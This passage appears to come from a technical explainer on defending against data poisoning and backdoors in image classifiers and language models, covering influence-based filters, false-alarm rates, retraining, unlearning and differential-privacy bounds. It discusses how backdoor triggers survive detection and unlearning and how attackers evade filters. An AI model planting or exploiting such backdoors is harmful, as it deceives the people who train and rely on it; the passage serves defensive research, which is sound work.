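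Delta-Influence addresses part of this problem. In one attack on CIFAR-100, all 125 poisons lost influence under every change to the test image that Li and colleagues plotted, but some of the 49,875 clean images also lost a lot. They therefore apply several changes and flag an example only if its influence falls sharply under nearly all of them. A human reviewer can restore some of the clean examples that are still flagged, at least if the poisons have false labels. Clean-label poisons are correctly labelled, so checking labels doesn't distinguish them from clean examples.

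Attackers who know which filter a defender uses can plan for it and make it less effective. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that attackers can get past filters even without this knowledge.

### Noisy scores and the cost of averaging

Scores that vary between training runs make poisons harder to separate from clean images. Suppose a poison's score is on average 1.5 points higher than a clean image's, and each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. With scores from one run, a cutoff that flags 5% of the clean images catches 44% of the poisons. Averaging over four runs halves the standard deviation, and a cutoff that still flags 5% of the clean images catches 91% of the poisons. Real gains may be smaller because some errors occur in every run, as Karthikeyan and Søgaard found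 in tests with 20 networks.

Training a model four times is practical for a small image classifier but takes far too much compute for a large language model. One alternative is to use checkpoints from a single run and correct the gradients for their length, which gave Hammoudeh and Lowd very stable scores. Another would be to average over many small models, which would probably learn the same backdoor, given the results of Souly and colleagues. But an example's influence on a small model may be a poor guide to its influence on a large one.

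### How many flagged examples are false alarms?

The table shows the results for two poison budgets, assuming a training set of 50,000 examples and a filter that flags the 5% with the highest scores and catches 90% of the poisons.

| | 500 poisons | 50 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged examples | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Poisons among them | 450 | 45 |
| Clean examples among them | 2,050 | 2,455 |
| Share of flagged examples that are poisons | 18% | 1.8% |
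| Poisons missed | 50 | 5 |

The filter is equally good in both columns. If $\pi$ is the share of poisons in the data, $r$ the share of them that the filter catches and $f$ the share of all examples that it flags, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,\pi}{f}$$

With $r=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, poisons are 18 times as common among the flagged examples as in the whole dataset. But if only one example in a thousand is a poison, fewer than 2% of the flagged examples are poisons.

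This invented filter resembles the best real ones. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, Delta-Influence caught 99.1% of the poisons with a precision of 17.6%, so it flagged about 2,800 images. Ranking by EK-FAC scores alone caught 67.1% with a precision of 2.8%, so it flagged about 12,000 images, nearly a quarter of the dataset. Across three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, EK-FAC's precision ranged from 0.4% to 3.2%, and TRAK's from 0.2% to 1.9%. Against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, EK-FAC had a precision of 0.8%, slightly below the 1% expected from choosing images at random.

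Filters that remove unusual images instead of influential ones can have the same difficulty. Geiping and colleagues tested one on gradient-matching poisons that made up 4% of CIFAR-10. The first 500 images it removed included 248 poisons, compared with 200 expected by chance, and the first 1,000 included 467, compared with 400. These chance figures imply that the filter was applied only to the attacker's class, where 2,000 of the 5,000 images were poisons. After removing 1,000 images, a fifth of that class, it had still missed more than three quarters of the poisons.

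False alarms are acceptable when the defender can retrain and the deleted examples are easy to replace. In the gradient-matching test by Li and colleagues, a network retrained without the flagged images, about 2,800 of which were clean, reached 91.0% accuracy, compared with 92.2% for a network that kept all the clean images. Losing about one point of accuracy is reasonable if a wrong prediction could cause an accident.

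The harm is harder to accept when the flagged examples include most of the data on a rare disease or a small group of people. It may also outweigh the benefit. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found cases in which a defence made a regression model, which predicts a number instead of a class, perform worse than an unprotected one.

A defender can also have people check the flagged examples before deleting them. Checking 2,500 images at ten seconds each would take about seven hours, but checking the millions of documents that such a filter would flag in pretraining data is not practical.

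### Retraining without the flagged data

Li and colleagues deleted the examples that Delta-Influence flagged, retrained the model and counted the defence as successful if the attack then worked on fewer than 5% of the affected test inputs. It succeeded in all six combinations of attack and CIFAR dataset, averaged over three seeds. Deleting the examples that EK-FAC flagged succeeded in three of the six.

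Schoepf and Foster (2024) stress in *Potion* that retraining is the gold standard when the defender knows all the data to remove, but that the new model can learn the same trigger from undetected poisons. A hypothetical filter that catches 450 of 500 poisons leaves 50 in the data. Fifty may be too few for a weak attack to work, but Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a face-recognition model with only 57 poisons.

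### Can unlearning replace retraining?

Unlearning, which adjusts the existing model, can take much less computation than retraining. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under conditions that favoured the defender. Each method was given the complete list of poisons and could use up to 10% as much computation as the original training. The models were a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and the 355-million-weight version of GPT-2, an older language model, fine-tuned on film reviews.

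None of the eight methods worked against all the attacks. The table gives results for an indiscriminate attack on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight runs. The unlearning methods ran for ten epochs.

| Model | Accuracy, 750 poisons | Accuracy, 1,250 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| More training on the clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| More training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
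| Last layers trained again from random weights | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Retraining without the poisons | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Continuing to train on the clean data recovered most of the lost accuracy. SCRUB, which trains the model to match its old outputs on clean data and depart from them on the poisons, recovered much of it. (The claim in the paper's text that SCRUB completely failed here doesn't match the figures in its table.) Adjusting only the last layers made the model worse. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps on the poisons, reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

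More training on clean data was much less useful against gradient matching. It kept the network's accuracy high but typically failed to remove the attack. Gradient ascent reduced this attack's success on ResNet-18 but had no similar benefit against a text backdoor in GPT-2.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also designed a harmless poison to reveal whether a model has really forgotten an example. They add random noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $s$ to a training image and keep a record of it. After training, they compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original image and measure

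$$I=\frac{g\cdot\xi}{s\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

If the model has no trace of the noise, this value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the mean is higher if the model has learned from the noisy image. This test found traces that a standard check had missed. In the standard check, a low enough loss on an example suggests that the model trained on it. Most unlearning methods did well on that check.

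Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why unlearning fails. Poisons may move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so ten epochs may be too few to move them back. They may also move the weights in directions that the gradients of clean examples hardly affect. Experiments with linear and logistic regression supported both ideas, but those models are much simpler than the networks on which unlearning failed.

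The direction of the shift can matter. In the toy model of a visible trigger, further training on clean examples reduces the trigger's weight only through the penalty on large weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, a penalty strength of 0.0005 and 100 steps per epoch, the weight falls by about 5% in ten epochs, so the backdoor could easily survive.

Li and colleagues obtained better results. They also used gradient-matching poisons, which they expected to be hard to remove, based on the work of Pawelczyk and colleagues. Their main success came from retraining, so it doesn't contradict that work, which was about substitutes for retraining that need less compute. But they also report that one substitute, which continues training on the data that remain after detection, removed poisons about as well as retraining did, and this conflicts with the earlier result. They used fewer poisons and a different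 training procedure, and either might explain the difference.

They also found that false alarms affect unlearning methods differently. Retraining and continued training tolerated them well. SCRUB and SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most for the flagged examples, both removed the attacks but reduced the model's accuracy. An unlearning method that works on a perfect list of poisons may therefore be a bad choice when the list comes from a real detector.

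*MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that how well they removed known poisons varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. One method could no longer keep the network accurate when the number of false labels to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000. These results support the conclusion that unlearning sometimes removes poisons, but that the defender has to check it against the particular attack. This is a more limited claim than the one in the title of the paper by Pawelczyk and colleagues.

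Unlearning may work better than retraining when the defender has found only some of the poisons, because weakening the weights that a trigger relies on could disable the trigger for every poison that uses it. Schoepf and Foster adapted SSD for this purpose and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But deletion can also be risky, since *Hidden Poison* describes attacks that take effect only after someone removes certain examples.

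### A limit set in advance

Differential privacy limits the effect of poisons without detecting them. Researchers developed it to stop a model from revealing too much about any one person's data. The training program adds random noise so that changing a single example can't greatly change the probability of any outcome. Let $M(D)$ be the model that training on $D$ produces, which is random because of the noise. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible models, the training method must satisfy

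$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller privacy parameter $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}$ requires the two distributions of trained models to be more alike, which generally takes more noise. $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}$ is unrelated to ε, the perturbation bound on an image's pixels.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what this guarantee implies for poisoning. Their attacker knows the whole training set, the training method and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise that the program will actually draw. The attacker can change, add or delete up to $k$ examples and wants to minimise the expected value of some cost, such as the adversarial loss. If the cost is never negative, and $J(D)$ is its expected value after training on the clean data, then any poisoned dataset $\tilde D$ satisfies

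$$J(\tilde D)\ge e^{-k\,\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}}\,J(D)$$

The proof changes one example at a time. The expected value of a non-negative cost is the integral, over all $a \ge 0$, of the probability that the cost is greater than $a$. Under differential privacy, changing one example can't reduce any of these probabilities below $e^{-\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}}$ times its previous value, so the same limit applies to the expected cost. After $k$ changes, the expected cost is at least $e^{-k\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}}$ times its original value.

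With ten changed examples and $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}=0.1$, the factor is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. If the mean adversarial loss on clean data is 6.0, the attacker can't lower it below about 2.2, which is a useful guarantee. With $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}=1$, the factor is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045, and the lower limit on the loss is about 0.0003, so the guarantee is almost worthless.

The bound is also a limit on expected influence. By the definition of group influence, a group $P$ of $k$ poisons satisfies

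$$\bar{\mathcal I}(P,z')\le\big(1-e^{-k\,\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}}\big)\,J(D)$$

This holds no matter how the attacker chooses the poisons. The ordinary randomness of training also makes the attack harder, but it doesn't give the same guarantee.

Ma and colleagues' result for negative costs also limits the success rate. If we set the cost to −1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the result becomes

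$$\Pr[\text{success with poisons}]\le e^{k\,\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}}\,\Pr[\text{success without poisons}]$$

Suppose 1% of clean models already give the target the attacker's label. With ten poisons and $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}=0.1$, the success rate can't exceed 2.7%. With $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}=1$, the right-hand side is about 220, so the formula sets no limit, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

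The protection weakens quickly as the number of poisons grows. To keep the factor at 0.37 against 500 poisons, as in the dog-and-bird attack, the defender would need $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}=0.002$. A weaker form of differential privacy adds a small constant $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the definition. With $\delta=0.00001$, $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}=1$ and a cost of 1 for a failed attack and 0 for a success, the guarantee disappears at 13 changed examples, even if the attack would always fail on clean data.

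Real attacks may do less damage than the theory allows. Ma and colleagues attacked simple private learners by computing gradients for random draws of the noise, much as Engstrom and colleagues later used a new training run for each update. The attacks worked when the attacker could change enough examples, but they didn't reach the theoretical limit. This could mean that private training gives better protection than the bound guarantees, or that stronger attacks exist.

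The noise needed to defend deep networks has greatly reduced their accuracy. Geiping and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of gradient noise, using gradient-matching poisons with a budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16. The attack's success rate fell below 15% only when accuracy on ordinary images dropped by more than 20 percentage points.

That experiment used a simplified form of private training. The full method limits the length of each example's gradient before adding noise, so that no example can contribute much to a step. Geiping and colleagues limited only the length of the whole batch's gradient, so one example could in principle still determine most of it. The same noise therefore gives a weaker formal guarantee than it would in the full method. The result dates from 2020 and covers one small network, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how much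 private training reduces accuracy today.
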